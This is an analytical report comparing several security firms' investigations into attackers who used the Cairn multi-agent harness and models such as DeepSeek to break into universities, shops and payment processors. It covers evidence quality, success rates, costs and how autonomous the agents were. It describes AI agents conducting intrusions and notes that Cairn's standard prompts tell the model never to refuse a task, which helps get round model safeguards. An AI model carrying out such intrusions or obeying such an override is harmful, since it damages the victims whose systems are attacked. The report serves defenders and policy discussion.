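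As with the shared passwords in Unit 42's case, the operator supplied access that outsiders normally lack, so this session is weak evidence of what the agents could do alone. It does suggest that an operator might take a flaw the agents found on one server and decide where else it could be useful.

### What Amazon observed and what it inferred

Amazon read the operator's prompts and the agents' output directly, but several of the most widely repeated statements about the case are inferred from that material or from other sources.

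| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agents failed against some targets, then wrote files to a server and gained root access | Records on the open Cairn server | Observed in the records |
| The flaw was a zero-day | No earlier fix, report or advisory in public sources | Amazon's conclusion, with high confidence |
| A China-nexus actor ran the campaign | Language, time settings and choice of targets | Amazon's conclusion, with moderate confidence |
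| The attacker used the same flaw at a second university | A tunnel into a network that ran the same software | Amazon's inference |
| The vulnerable program was MONAI Label | The maintainers' advisory, which credits AWS | Reed's inference |

The agents may have misread some of their results, but the flaw was real, since MONAI Label's maintainers published an advisory and changed the code. That doesn't prove the agents gained root access on the university's server, but it makes their account much more believable. The university could settle the question by examining the machine, if it still has the evidence.

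High confidence that the flaw was a zero-day seems justified. The maintainers merged their fix into the project's code more than a month after the attack, as one would expect if they learned of the flaw afterwards. The flaw would still be a zero-day even if another attacker had found it earlier and kept it secret.

The evidence for the second university is weaker. Greig writes that the attacker used the apparent zero-day to breach it, while Zorz reports this as the belief of Amazon's analysts. Someone must have had access to the network before the tunnel could exist, so a compromise is very likely. The attacker could have used a stolen password or bought access from another criminal, but the same flaw is the most likely route because that network ran the vulnerable software. The safest count is one university break-in that appears in the records and a second that is probable, which is fewer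 than the "several universities" in Greig's opening.

The attribution rests on the language of the prompts, the time settings, and the choice of universities, which Amazon considers likely to be of strategic interest. Reed thinks the targets are the strongest clue, because anyone can plant a language or a clock setting. An operator who left the whole server open by accident seems unlikely to have planted them, although someone who wanted to mislead investigators might leave it open on purpose. The language and time settings would also fit an operator in Singapore, which uses Simplified Chinese and keeps the same time as China.

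The targets also don't show whether the attackers were spies or criminals. A university may hold research that a government wants, but it also has powerful computers, personal records and many small, neglected servers, all of which attract criminals. Seeking shell access doesn't distinguish them either, since both need it. Moderate confidence is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly too high. Amazon did not name a group.

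Amazon's post describes the program as a medical-imaging application without naming it. Reed matched it to MONAI Label through the advisory, which credits an AWS account with reporting the flaw. The public record of the flaw dates its first use in attacks to September 2026. The identification is close to certain because both the reporter and the date match.

### When a fix became available

News reports disagree on whether users could install a fix when Amazon published. *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* (Ferris, 2026) dates the patch to 18 November. *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) says no patched release existed, and *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (Bureau of AI) says the fix was due in the next release.

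The dates that Suriq collected from the project and from the US government resolve most of the disagreement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Newest fix available |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | The maintainers merge a fix into the project's public code | Unreleased code only |
| 18 November | They publish the advisory | Unreleased code only |
| 20 November | Amazon publishes its post | Unreleased code only |
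| 22 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.6 | Version 0.8.6 |
| 23 November | The US government lists the flaw as exploited | Version 0.8.6 |
| 25 November | The maintainers release version 0.8.8 | Version 0.8.8 |

By 18 November the maintainers had written a fix and announced the flaw, but had not included the fix in a release. Ferris probably mistook the date of the advisory for the date of the patch. Reports that users were still waiting for the fix were correct when Amazon published, but went out of date two days later.

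The flaw affects every version through 0.8.5, and version 0.8.6 fixes it. Suriq advises users to upgrade straight to 0.8.8 because it also fixes two other critical flaws. The maintainers also advise users to turn on the login, keep the server away from untrusted networks and run it with limited rights.

The delay carried some risk because the corrected code was public for 34 days before a release included it, and there was no advisory for the first 30. During that time, anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out the flaw, while most users had no reason to look. Publishing the advisory four days before the release is easier to defend. It gave attackers more information, but it also let users disconnect their servers or turn on the login immediately, and at least one attacker already knew about the flaw.

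Many servers may stay vulnerable for a while. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, notes that version 0.8.6 needs Python 3.11 or later, so a laboratory with an older set-up may have to update other software first. Reed asks who in a university is responsible for a tool like this and when anyone last checked whether outsiders could reach it. If a research group installed the program for one project, central IT staff may not know it exists.

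Installing the new version fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. A laboratory whose server was reachable from the internet before the update would also need to look for unfamiliar files and accounts. The agents exploited the flaw in September, more than ten weeks before the first fixed release, and others may have found it too.

### CISA's listing

On 23 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies had until 26 November, Thanksgiving, to deal with it.

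Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) notes that the deadline binds only those agencies, though other organisations can use it as a guide to how quickly to act. It therefore did not apply to the universities in Amazon's case, or to American universities and private hospitals. The catalogue lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as "unknown", meaning CISA has no confirmed case.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because an attacker can take over the server without an account. The score does not measure how many servers are exposed. MONAI Label is a specialised tool, so the total danger is probably much smaller than that of a flaw with the same score in a widely used email or web server. The score does reflect the risk to a hospital or laboratory that runs MONAI Label on an open network.

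CISA may have had separate evidence of exploitation when it listed the flaw, or it may have relied on Amazon's. The agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence that someone has exploited it, but Reed found that the entry links only to the maintainers' advisory and fix and doesn't identify the attacks behind the decision. CISA's own note on the flaw's public record listed no known exploitation, perhaps because nobody had updated it. The listing shows that CISA found the evidence of exploitation convincing, but it adds little to what Amazon had already published about who used the flaw and where.

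## Comparing the reports: victims, costs and human involvement

Amazon's case has the fewest break-ins of the six main investigations into Cairn's misuse. The NorForge row in the table covers only AIA0001, the busiest group in its survey, and uses Reuters' counts of sites and companies.

| Investigation | Attack dates in 2026 | Source of data | Targets | Reported successes | What counted as success | Attribution |
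|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | 10 to 15 September for the counted projects, active since July | Recovered staging server and shops' public websites | 105 projects | At least 27 companies | Compromise to any degree | Chinese-language operator, financial motive |
| VULONE | 24 September to 14 October | Open directory, then the server itself | 66 active projects | 48 projects | A planted page or better | China-linked, financial motive |
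| NorForge (AIA0001) | 25 September to about 16 October | Open control panels | About 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | Reaching the project's goal, often lasting access | Chinese-language group, financial motive |
| Unit 42 | August and September | Cairn's logs | At least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | Unauthorised access or data taken | China-nexus intelligence collection, moderate confidence |
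| Amazon | 8 to 10 September | Open Cairn server | A list of university addresses | One university, and a second by inference | Ability to run commands | China-nexus, moderate confidence |
| SOCRadar | 17 to 25 November | Open server | 26 payment and affiliate providers | Three processors | Card data taken | Unknown operator, financial motive |

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Dividing successes by targets gives about 8% for AIA0001, 26% for Gambit's operator, 53% for Unit 42's and 73% for VULONE's. These rates measure different things, so they don't show that VULONE's operator was almost nine times as successful as AIA0001.

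Unit 42's rate is a share of organisations, and VULONE's is a share of projects. Gambit's rate divides the number of companies by the number of projects, although one project can cover several companies. If each project had covered two companies, the same 27 break-ins would give a rate of 13%.

The definition of success matters even more. If VULONE had counted only full control of a machine, its rate would be 6 of 66, or 9%, about the same as AIA0001's. The definition also changes the rate for the earlier campaign in which an attacker ran DeepSeek in Hermes. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 confirmed three successes among more than 460 targets, which is less than 1%. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* quotes Unit 42 as confirming data theft from three targets and the ability to run commands on 11 others. Counting both gives 14 successes, or 3%.

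Deleted projects could also change the rates. Gambit's 105 projects include 57 deleted ones, whereas VULONE counted only active projects. VULONE found 116 worker containers on its operator's platform. If each had belonged to a separate project and all the missing projects had failed, VULONE's rate would fall from 73% to 41%.

Some successes also rest on agents' reports that nobody checked, and false reports matter most when the success rate is low. If agents wrongly reported success in 2% of failed attempts, about 22 of AIA0001's 100 reported break-ins would be false, because more than 1,100 attempts failed. VULONE's operator had so few failures that all 48 successes would probably be real.

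Averaging the four success rates does not give a useful estimate of how often Cairn works. The simple average is 40%, but dividing total successes by total targets gives 13%, because AIA0001 accounts for most of the targets. The number of organisations affected is more informative, since even an 8% success rate produced more than 100 victims.

### Whether operators and victims appear twice

It is unknown whether the operator described in Gambit's report also runs AIA0001. Snorre presents that report as the reason for NorForge's search, but this link between the investigations doesn't show that the attackers are connected.

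There is some reason to suspect that the two operators are the same. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), AIA0001's campaign began on 25 September, three days after Gambit published its findings. The timing would fit an operator who had just lost a server. Both operators used Chinese and attacked online shops. They may also have used the same DeepSeek model, if the worker's name on the NorForge panels is accurate.

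But VULONE's operator also matches Gambit's in language, targets and timing, and VULONE still did not attribute its case to the "SOUL" campaign, which is almost certainly Gambit's. Such matches are therefore weak evidence.

Gambit's operator passed Strix reports to Cairn and typed many instructions into Hermes, while AIA0001 fed tasks to Cairn automatically. AIA0001 attacked about 57 sites a day, compared with about 18 projects a day on Gambit's server. One operator could have automated more of the work and expanded within ten days, so these differences are only modest evidence of two operators. Shared access keys, identical skimmer code or a common destination for stolen data would be much stronger evidence than any of these comparisons, and would point to a single operator.

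The successes in the table add up to about 190, but some victims may be counted more than once. VULONE's 48 are projects, and two projects can have the same target. A shop that Gambit's operator broke into in mid-September could also be on AIA0001's list from October, whether or not the same person was behind both attacks. If all 27 of Gambit's companies were also on AIA0001's list, the total would fall to about 160.

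The total could also be too low. In Gambit's report on the campaign, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) estimates that the operator had affected at least tens of other companies since July. According to the report's headline, agents are "breaking into hundreds" of retailers, but the text supports hundreds of attacks and fewer break-ins.

Double counting is much less likely for the other three investigations, whose victims are mostly payment processors, universities and organisations of interest to spies. Gambit and NorForge have both been notifying victims, so they could largely settle whether any were counted twice by comparing their lists privately.

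### What $25, $5 and $3 pay for

The three published costs are mainly fees for using AI models, but they cover different parts of an attack.

| Investigation | Published cost | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | $25.46 per completed scan | The operator's own average over 101 scans | Unfinished scans, servers, labour and probably Cairn's work |
| NorForge | About $5 per project | Estimated model use, including failed and interrupted projects | Servers, labour and the cost of selecting targets |
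| SOCRadar | About $3 per run | $75.77 in model fees for 24 Strix runs | Four later runs, Cairn's work, servers, proxies and labour |

Gambit gives the average cost per "company" in its report's title and per "target" in its headline, while Constantin gives it per scan. "Scan" is the most accurate, because the figure comes from the operator's review of completed scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. The average probably includes scans that found nothing useful, since a scan can be completed without finding anything useful.

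Sela also estimated that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000. The operator's OpenRouter account showed spending of $7,005.71 over four weeks, followed by three weeks with about twice as many model calls per day. Dividing $18,000 by the 27 known victims from September gives about $670 per compromised company. The true average is probably lower, because the spending also paid for the earlier break-ins.

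NorForge's estimate of $5 per project is the least certain of the three, because the researchers could not see how many tokens the agents had used. Reuters gives an estimate of about $5,000 for the whole campaign. That is consistent with $5 for each of more than 1,000 projects, but it probably comes from the same calculation, so it doesn't confirm NorForge's estimate. Radar Digital's figure of $50 per successful break-in also depends on an uncertain success rate.

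SOCRadar's $3 figure comes from a bill, so it is more precise, but it covers less of the attack. ThreatRoundup describes it as the cost per target, although Faisal makes clear that it is the model cost of one Strix run. Cairn's agents probably stole the cards afterwards. The figure excludes that work, the two servers and whatever the operator paid to use a pool of 3,537 proxies.

The $25 cost in Gambit's case and the $3 cost in SOCRadar's are the most comparable pair because both seem to be for Strix scans, but the operators used different models. The operator in Gambit's case used GLM 5.2 and later DeepSeek V4 Pro, whereas the one in SOCRadar's used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is probably much cheaper to run. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that attacks became eight times cheaper in three months.

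VULONE's token count allows a rough check on NorForge's estimate. Strix used 7.44 billion tokens in SOCRadar's case, so its operator paid roughly one cent per million tokens. At that price, the 36.7 billion tokens in VULONE's case would have cost about $400, or $6 per active project. This is close to NorForge's $5 estimate, but VULONE's operator may have used a more expensive model and paid partly through subscriptions.

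None of the figures includes the operator's time. Gambit's operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes. If reading the results and typing each prompt took two minutes, that would be 65 hours of work. Labour could be a large part of the total cost, especially for an operator who could earn a good salary elsewhere. Still, all these estimates put the model fees for a break-in below $1,000, probably less than most companies pay for one professional penetration test.

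### What "autonomous" means in each case

The division of work between humans and software varied from case to case. SOCRadar's row in the table describes the Strix stage because much less is known about how the operator ran Cairn.

| Investigation | Choosing targets | Gathering information beforehand | Setting the goal | Choosing actions | Stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | Operator | Strix, for some targets | Operator | Agents | A few typed prompts per target |
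| VULONE | Probably the operator | Unclear | Probably the operator | Agents | Unclear |
| NorForge (AIA0001) | Largely automatic | Automated browser | Operator, with preferred methods | Agents | Apparently little |
| Unit 42 | Operator | Sometimes the operator | Operator, often in one line | Agents | Retries with a stronger model |
| Amazon | Operator | Agents | Operator | Agents | Access to a second network and new instructions |
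| SOCRadar | Operator, after screening shops | Strix | Operator, in a single prompt | Agents | A change of model for the last four runs |

In all six cases, agents chose most of the individual actions. Amazon uses "autonomous" in roughly this sense. Bot Mutiny quotes Amazon's statement that the agents worked "without the operator choosing each next step", which is compatible with a human choosing the universities and later directing the agents into another network.

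According to Reuters, the hacker in the AIA0001 case outsourced the break-ins almost entirely to AI, and Fagerland sees them as evidence that agents can complete complex intrusions without human intervention. The hacker also automated much of the target selection, but that did not necessarily require an AI agent to make a decision, because an ordinary program can check whether a shop accepts orders.

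"Lightly supervised" would be a more accurate description of the campaign in Gambit's report than Gambit's own "almost entirely unattended". The operator typed an average of 7.5 prompts in each Hermes session, often to suggest a next step or ask whether a weakness was worth pursuing. This is little work for each target, but it shows that a human was reading results and influencing the attack.

Many of the operations Unit 42 reported needed little human work once they began, though their autonomy is less impressive where the operator also supplied passwords. In SOCRadar's case, a single prompt was enough for Strix to find and test weaknesses, but this is little evidence of who directed the later theft of the cards. VULONE's records show agents working on a huge scale, but token and project counts don't show how often the operator gave them hints.

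*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) covers Dekel and Fakterman's study of more than 10 other campaigns, in which human attackers broke in, planted a web shell and then handed control to an agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, or one every 10 or 11 seconds. AIA0001 appears to have used agents to gain access that a human could exploit later, and only this approach shows that autonomous agents can break in.

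### The operators researchers did not see

VULONE, NorForge, Amazon and SOCRadar all began with something an operator had left open on the internet. Gambit also worked from an attacker's server. This evidence largely omits operators who protect their servers and delete their records, so it can't show what a typical Cairn user does.

Large campaigns are also easier to find, so the known campaigns are probably larger than average. AIA0001 had 14 panels, which gave a search 14 chances to discover it. A search could easily miss an operator with one panel and two targets.

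The effect on success rates is harder to predict. Someone who forgets to add a login may be careless in other ways, so careful operators might succeed more often. But they might also choose better-protected targets and fail more often.

Sometimes the agent makes the mistake that exposes an attacker. In the Hermes campaign, Unit 42 could see the attacker's tools because the agent had started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed them. This could also happen to a careful operator, so the evidence may include some attackers who tried to protect their systems.

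NorForge found no obvious state-sponsored activity. This is consistent with the later China-nexus reports, because the label "China-nexus" doesn't establish that a state directed the activity. The campaign Amazon recorded also ended around 10 September, and the operations Unit 42 reported took place in August and September. NorForge made its first finds around 2 October, so some of the panels in those cases may have gone offline before it looked.

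NorForge's sample was also small, because the more than 20 malicious panels apparently belonged to only a few operators, perhaps three. Even if one in five operators with open panels worked for a state, a random sample of three would include none about half the time. If state-backed operators protect their panels better than criminals do, the chance of missing them is higher.

### How much of the credit belongs to Cairn

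Cairn was never the only reason an attack succeeded. In Gambit's and SOCRadar's cases, Strix found weaknesses before Cairn took over, and the operator in Gambit's case also used Hermes for guidance and some direct hacking. The attackers in Unit 42's case had added their own package of skills. Amazon's case is better evidence of what Cairn and a model can do together, because the agents found an unknown flaw without any apparent hint.

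Weak targets also explain much of the attacks' success. An attacker could have exploited many of the same weaknesses with a different harness, and some required little more than an ordinary scanner.

In Unit 42's two cases, attackers using Cairn breached 10 of at least 19 organisations, while the attacker using Hermes had between three and 14 confirmed successes among more than 460 targets. The difference in rates probably has more to do with how the attackers chose and pursued their targets than with the quality of the two harnesses. The Hermes attacker tested many systems for a few known flaws, and most of the systems in one automated search did not respond. Cairn's agents could work on a single organisation for two days.

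Harnesses other than Cairn can also keep agents working on an attack for hours with little help. In SOCRadar's case, Strix made more than 40,000 tool calls over 28 runs, an average of more than 1,400 per run. In Gambit's case, Strix's runs averaged more than four hours.

Cairn's most likely contribution is convenience. An operator can use it for free to run many projects at once and keep what the agents learn, without building the coordination software. Mirko Zorz reports that its standard prompts also include an instruction never to refuse a task, which may make it easier to get around the model's safeguards. This convenience matters most to an operator with many targets and little time. Without Cairn, many of these operators would probably have used another harness, perhaps with more effort or fewer simultaneous attacks.

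The attack records can't replace a direct test of one model with and without Cairn, because the operators had different targets, used different models and tools, and gave the agents different amounts of help.

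## How the developer, researchers and others responded

Cairn's developer had warned users against unauthorised attacks before any security company reported one. The project's README, *Cairn*, contained a disclaimer by 2 August 2026, about seven weeks before Gambit published its findings. In it, the developer limits Cairn's intended use to environments where the user has explicit authorisation, makes users solely responsible for what they do with the program, and rejects responsibility for any damage or legal consequences.

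The disclaimer has little practical effect. Honest testers already need permission, and attackers are unlikely to stop because of a README. It also adds no enforceable restriction to the licence, since the AGPLv3 gives everyone unlimited permission to run the unmodified program. It probably helps the developer most, by making it harder to argue that they encouraged a particular attack.

### The developer's later statement

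In October, Reuters sent questions to the developer, who uses the name le1xia0 on social media. The developer acknowledged the message but did not immediately answer, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the Reuters article. This is not evidence of a position on the attacks, because a developer whose program has just appeared in a criminal investigation has good reasons to be careful with a reporter.

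The developer had recently described Cairn in a post on X as a new type of multi-agent architecture that "was not designed for hacking attacks", and said that harmful attacks were "not my intention".

The statement about intention is plausible, but the one about design needs a qualification. The README gives "get a shell" as an example of a goal, and the operator in Amazon's case gave the agents almost the same goal. An authorised tester would too, so the example doesn't suggest that the developer wanted anyone to commit crimes, but the developer did intend Cairn to break into computers with permission.

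Cairn's standard prompts include an instruction never to refuse a task, which is harder to defend. The instruction has a legitimate use, because models sometimes refuse authorised tests. But it also weakens one of the few obstacles an intruder faces, and a developer worried about misuse could leave it out and let testers add it themselves.

A more useful change would be a login that is on by default, which slabb did not find in the version it examined. This would protect clients whose weaknesses testers now publish by accident, but it would also hide more criminals from researchers, since NorForge and Amazon both got their findings from panels without a login. Protecting clients still seems more important, because they did nothing wrong and researchers have other ways to study attackers.

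Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's network of decoy systems received requests from agents running on ARTEX. Moses reports that these requests included the agents' operating memory from criminal campaigns. Decoys can therefore catch operators who have locked their control panels, which makes them a useful check on evidence drawn mostly from careless operators.

### Whether the threat is new

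In its account of the university attacks, which Constantin quotes, Amazon wrote that "agentic offensive operations are already happening". The records of several campaigns support this modest claim. Fagerland, a researcher at NorForge, went further, telling Reuters "It's a new world now" and that the agents' methods were "not script kiddie stuff". A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's programs without understanding them.

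According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), the Italian government's incident-response team, CSIRT Italia, also observed agents going beyond simple automation by combining minor weaknesses into complex attacks and writing malicious code on the spot to evade security software. The team concluded that even loosely organised attackers could now achieve results that used to require skilled people. The Italian and Swiss warnings cover Cairn, ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness together, so they are weak evidence of what Cairn itself can do.

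Others put less weight on novelty. In *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, Otto (2026) summarises new guidance from CISA and alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany as describing familiar attacks that move faster and reach further. Unit 42 and Britain's NCSC had reached much the same view. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an agent can skilfully link several well-known weaknesses. Fagerland was impressed more by the agents' persistence and reasoning than by any single flaw they used.

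Anthropic argues that people worry too much about AI writing new exploits and too little about the rest of an attack. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who used AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. Most of the operations used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack, but humans still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This matches the division of work in most of the Cairn cases.

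The company also warns investigators that they can no longer infer an attacker's skill from the sophistication of an attack. In its cases, lone criminals and a hacktivist ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A long and clever chain of actions in a Cairn attack is therefore very poor evidence of a state's involvement, and Amazon and Unit 42 were right to base their attributions on other clues.

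Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. The increase is a sign of rapid adoption, but it doesn't mean that attacks have doubled, because a reachable agent may belong to a penetration tester or an ordinary business.

### Advice to defenders

Because most of the attacks use familiar weaknesses, the usual advice applies, which is to install security fixes quickly, strengthen logins and permissions, and connect fewer systems to the internet. The Cairn cases give some idea of how much each measure would help.

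| Measure | Where it could have helped | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes quickly | Old, publicly known flaws in Unit 42's case | MONAI Label in September, when no fix existed |
| Stronger logins | Weak and default passwords in Unit 42's and SOCRadar's cases | Flaws that let an intruder bypass the login |
| Fewer exposed systems | The university's MONAI Label server | Online shops, which customers have to reach |
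| Faster response to alerts | AIA0001's break-ins, which took about 23 hours on average | The 11-minute attack on MONAI Label |

Reducing exposure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it also protects against undiscovered flaws. Putting the universities' MONAI Label servers on a private network could have protected them in September. Many organisations also have a server they no longer need and could shut down with little effort.

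Attackers used to have little reason to examine an obscure system with an unusual set-up. Anthropic believes this protection has gone, because AI can quickly make sense of unfamiliar systems. For example, AIA0001 agents gave up on a company's main application and found a forgotten control panel. An organisation therefore needs a list of everything it has on the internet, including sites that contractors run.

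Stronger logins usually include a second check, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. A second check would not have removed the access token at the semiconductor company in Unit 42's case, so after a break-in a company has to cancel tokens and access keys as well as change passwords.

Security software that recognises known malicious files may become less useful. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group used its own tools, not Cairn, but Cairn's agents also change their methods from one victim to the next. Defenders have a better chance of spotting behaviour that attackers find hard to avoid, such as creating an administrator account that no one requested.

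On 27 August, almost a month before Gambit's report, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence. They described a narrow "defenders' window" before AI attacks become more sophisticated, according to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. Several of them sell the AI that defenders would buy, so they would benefit from such a surge. The basic argument is still sound, because a company that runs an agent against its own systems can find a weakness before an intruder does. But it also needs staff with time to fix what the agent finds, which small organisations often lack.

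### CyberStrikeAI and the dispute over open tools

CyberStrikeAI, an earlier open-source AI framework, also caused an argument about publication. A Chinese developer known as Ed1s0nZ created its repository in November 2025. The framework combines more than 100 security tools with AI agents, and its page describes it as an "auditable, traceable, and collaborative testing environment for security teams".

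Within months, the security company Team Cymru connected Cairn to a suspected Russian-speaking attacker who had compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. The Hacker News reported that the company found 21 internet addresses running the program between 20 January and 26 February 2026. In November, Kaspersky described another campaign, in which attackers broke into educational organisations in Africa and Latin America and then used Cairn to extend their control.

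In CSO Online's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026), David Shipley of Beauceron Security called the release "irresponsible" because the program was sophisticated enough to cause real harm. Security researchers have long published tools that criminals also use, but Shipley thinks this case is different in kind, and compared the change to going "from muskets to AK-47s". Shipley also feared that lawmakers would overreact and harm good-faith research.

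The people who publish these tools argue that defenders need them. According to CyberStrikeAI's page, security teams can replay a record of each attack step by step, which helps a tester explain a weakness to the people who must fix it. Ed1s0nZ, the tool's developer, said that everything on the account was "purely for research and learning". That claim is hard to accept in full, because the account also offered a ransomware program and prompts for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Ed1s0nZ's statements and projects are not evidence about the motives of Cairn's developer.

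The general case for open tools does not depend on Ed1s0nZ's motives. A small company that can't afford a professional test can test itself with a free program, and anyone can inspect open code before trusting it with a network. NorForge found many apparently legitimate red teams using Cairn. Attackers with money or skill can build their own tools, as the Russian group in Anthropic's report did, so withholding public tools mostly affects people who can't build their own.

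Anthropic's report notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. The people who download them include many criminals. A criminal who would once have needed months to build this tooling can now download it and start the same day.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the open version about two months later, after further abuse. Team Cymru's findings about the program's misuse had been public since early March, well before the purchase. ThreatBook has replaced the open version with CyberStrikeAI Pro and may benefit commercially from ending the free one, though its concern about abuse could still be sincere.

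| | CyberStrikeAI | Cairn |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Security testing | General problem-solving |
| Security tools included | More than 100 | None in the core engine |
| Login on the control panel | Yes | None by default |
| Following on GitHub | More than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks | About 1,900 stars and 269 forks in June |
| Warning to test only with permission | Yes | Yes |
| Owner's response to misuse | Withdrew the open version | Said that harmful attacks were not the intention |

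Independent copies of the program were still online when The Hacker News reported its withdrawal on 30 November, and attackers who already had the program could keep using it. ThreatBook warned users to question the safety of such copies, to which someone could add malicious code.

Withdrawing Cairn would probably achieve even less. Hundreds of people had already copied it by June, and its design is simple enough that a competent programmer, perhaps with an AI agent's help, could rebuild it from the README. Withdrawal would make it harder for new users to get started and end the developer's updates, which might discourage a few of the least skilled attackers, but it would also take a free tool from testers who use it properly. Safer default settings seem a better response to Cairn's misuse than removal.

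### GitHub's position

GitHub explicitly allows "dual-use" security software, which can serve both defenders and attackers, under rules it adopted in 2021. It wrote the rules after researchers objected to its removal of exploit code for Microsoft's email software. The rules forbid people to use GitHub itself to support an active attack, for example by delivering malware to victims from the site. They also let the company restrict dual-use material in rare cases of widespread abuse of that kind.

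GitHub's rules probably permit Cairn. Its operators download the program and then attack from their own servers, so GitHub does not deliver anything to the victims. Zeljka Zorz linked to the repository on 23 November, and a news story about the Perplexity attack linked to it on 3 December, which suggests that GitHub had left it online.

Besides hiding the source code, GitHub could remove the ready-made worker container that Cairn's standard set-up downloads from the site. That would interrupt new installations until someone hosted a copy elsewhere, but it would not affect the newer mode that runs without containers.

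### Model providers

Anthropic reports that it disrupted each of the operations in its study, improved its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. Those models have additional safeguards against hacking.

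This is encouraging, though a company can count only the misuse it detects. The result is also weak evidence about Cairn, because most known Cairn projects used DeepSeek or GLM models. Anthropic may never see the requests of an operator who runs Claude Code with another company's model.

Among the other providers, OpenAI had disabled an account linked to the earlier Hermes campaign, and Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Neither step stops attackers from using weights that are already on their computers.

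Closing accounts also fails when attackers are using a victim's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The intruder in the Perplexity case was looking for cloud credentials for a similar purpose. Providers therefore need to watch for sudden changes in how a trusted customer uses a model, and customers need to protect AI keys as carefully as payment details.

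The companies that resell access may be better able to intervene. The operators in Gambit's and SOCRadar's cases both reached DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, which could in principle suspend their accounts. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an attacker could then rent computers and run the model directly, but this takes more effort and probably costs more for a small operation.

The Italian and Swiss warnings also cover DeepSeek Harness, which is awkward for DeepSeek because the company publishes it under its own GitHub account. The inclusion of Harness alongside ARTEX and Cairn shows how hard it would be to write a rule against "AI hacking tools", because a ban on specialised frameworks would miss general-purpose programs such as Hermes.

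### VULONE's entry into the operator's server

Unlike SOCRadar and NorForge, VULONE entered an operator's server. Its headline includes "We Hacked Their Infrastructure", but in the text the company describes its access as "under authorization".

The two phrases suggest very different things. Many countries prohibit accessing a computer without permission, including the United States and Singapore, where VULONE says the hosting company is located. Their laws have no general exception for a private company that breaks into a criminal's machine. If VULONE had valid permission, its work was closer to an authorised inspection, and the headline is mostly marketing.

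It matters who gave that permission, which the word "authorization" alone doesn't make clear. The operator, who rented the server, is unlikely to have agreed. The hosting company might have had a contractual right to inspect a machine used for crime and to let a specialist do it, or the police might have had a legal power to search it. A victim could not normally authorise entry into someone else's server, even to recover its own data.

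The material VULONE preserved may help victims learn what happened and help investigators identify the operator. It gives a more complete account than the open directory alone would have. But entering a live server can change files or alert its user, so a court might ask for a careful record of each step before relying on the material.

VULONE also named many of the targets in its report, only days after the directory closed. NorForge and Unit 42 withheld such names. Naming a target can warn its customers and press it to investigate, but it also tells other intruders where to look while weaknesses may still be unfixed. It can also be unfair, because readers may assume that the agents broke into every organisation listed, and VULONE's figures do not support that for every project.
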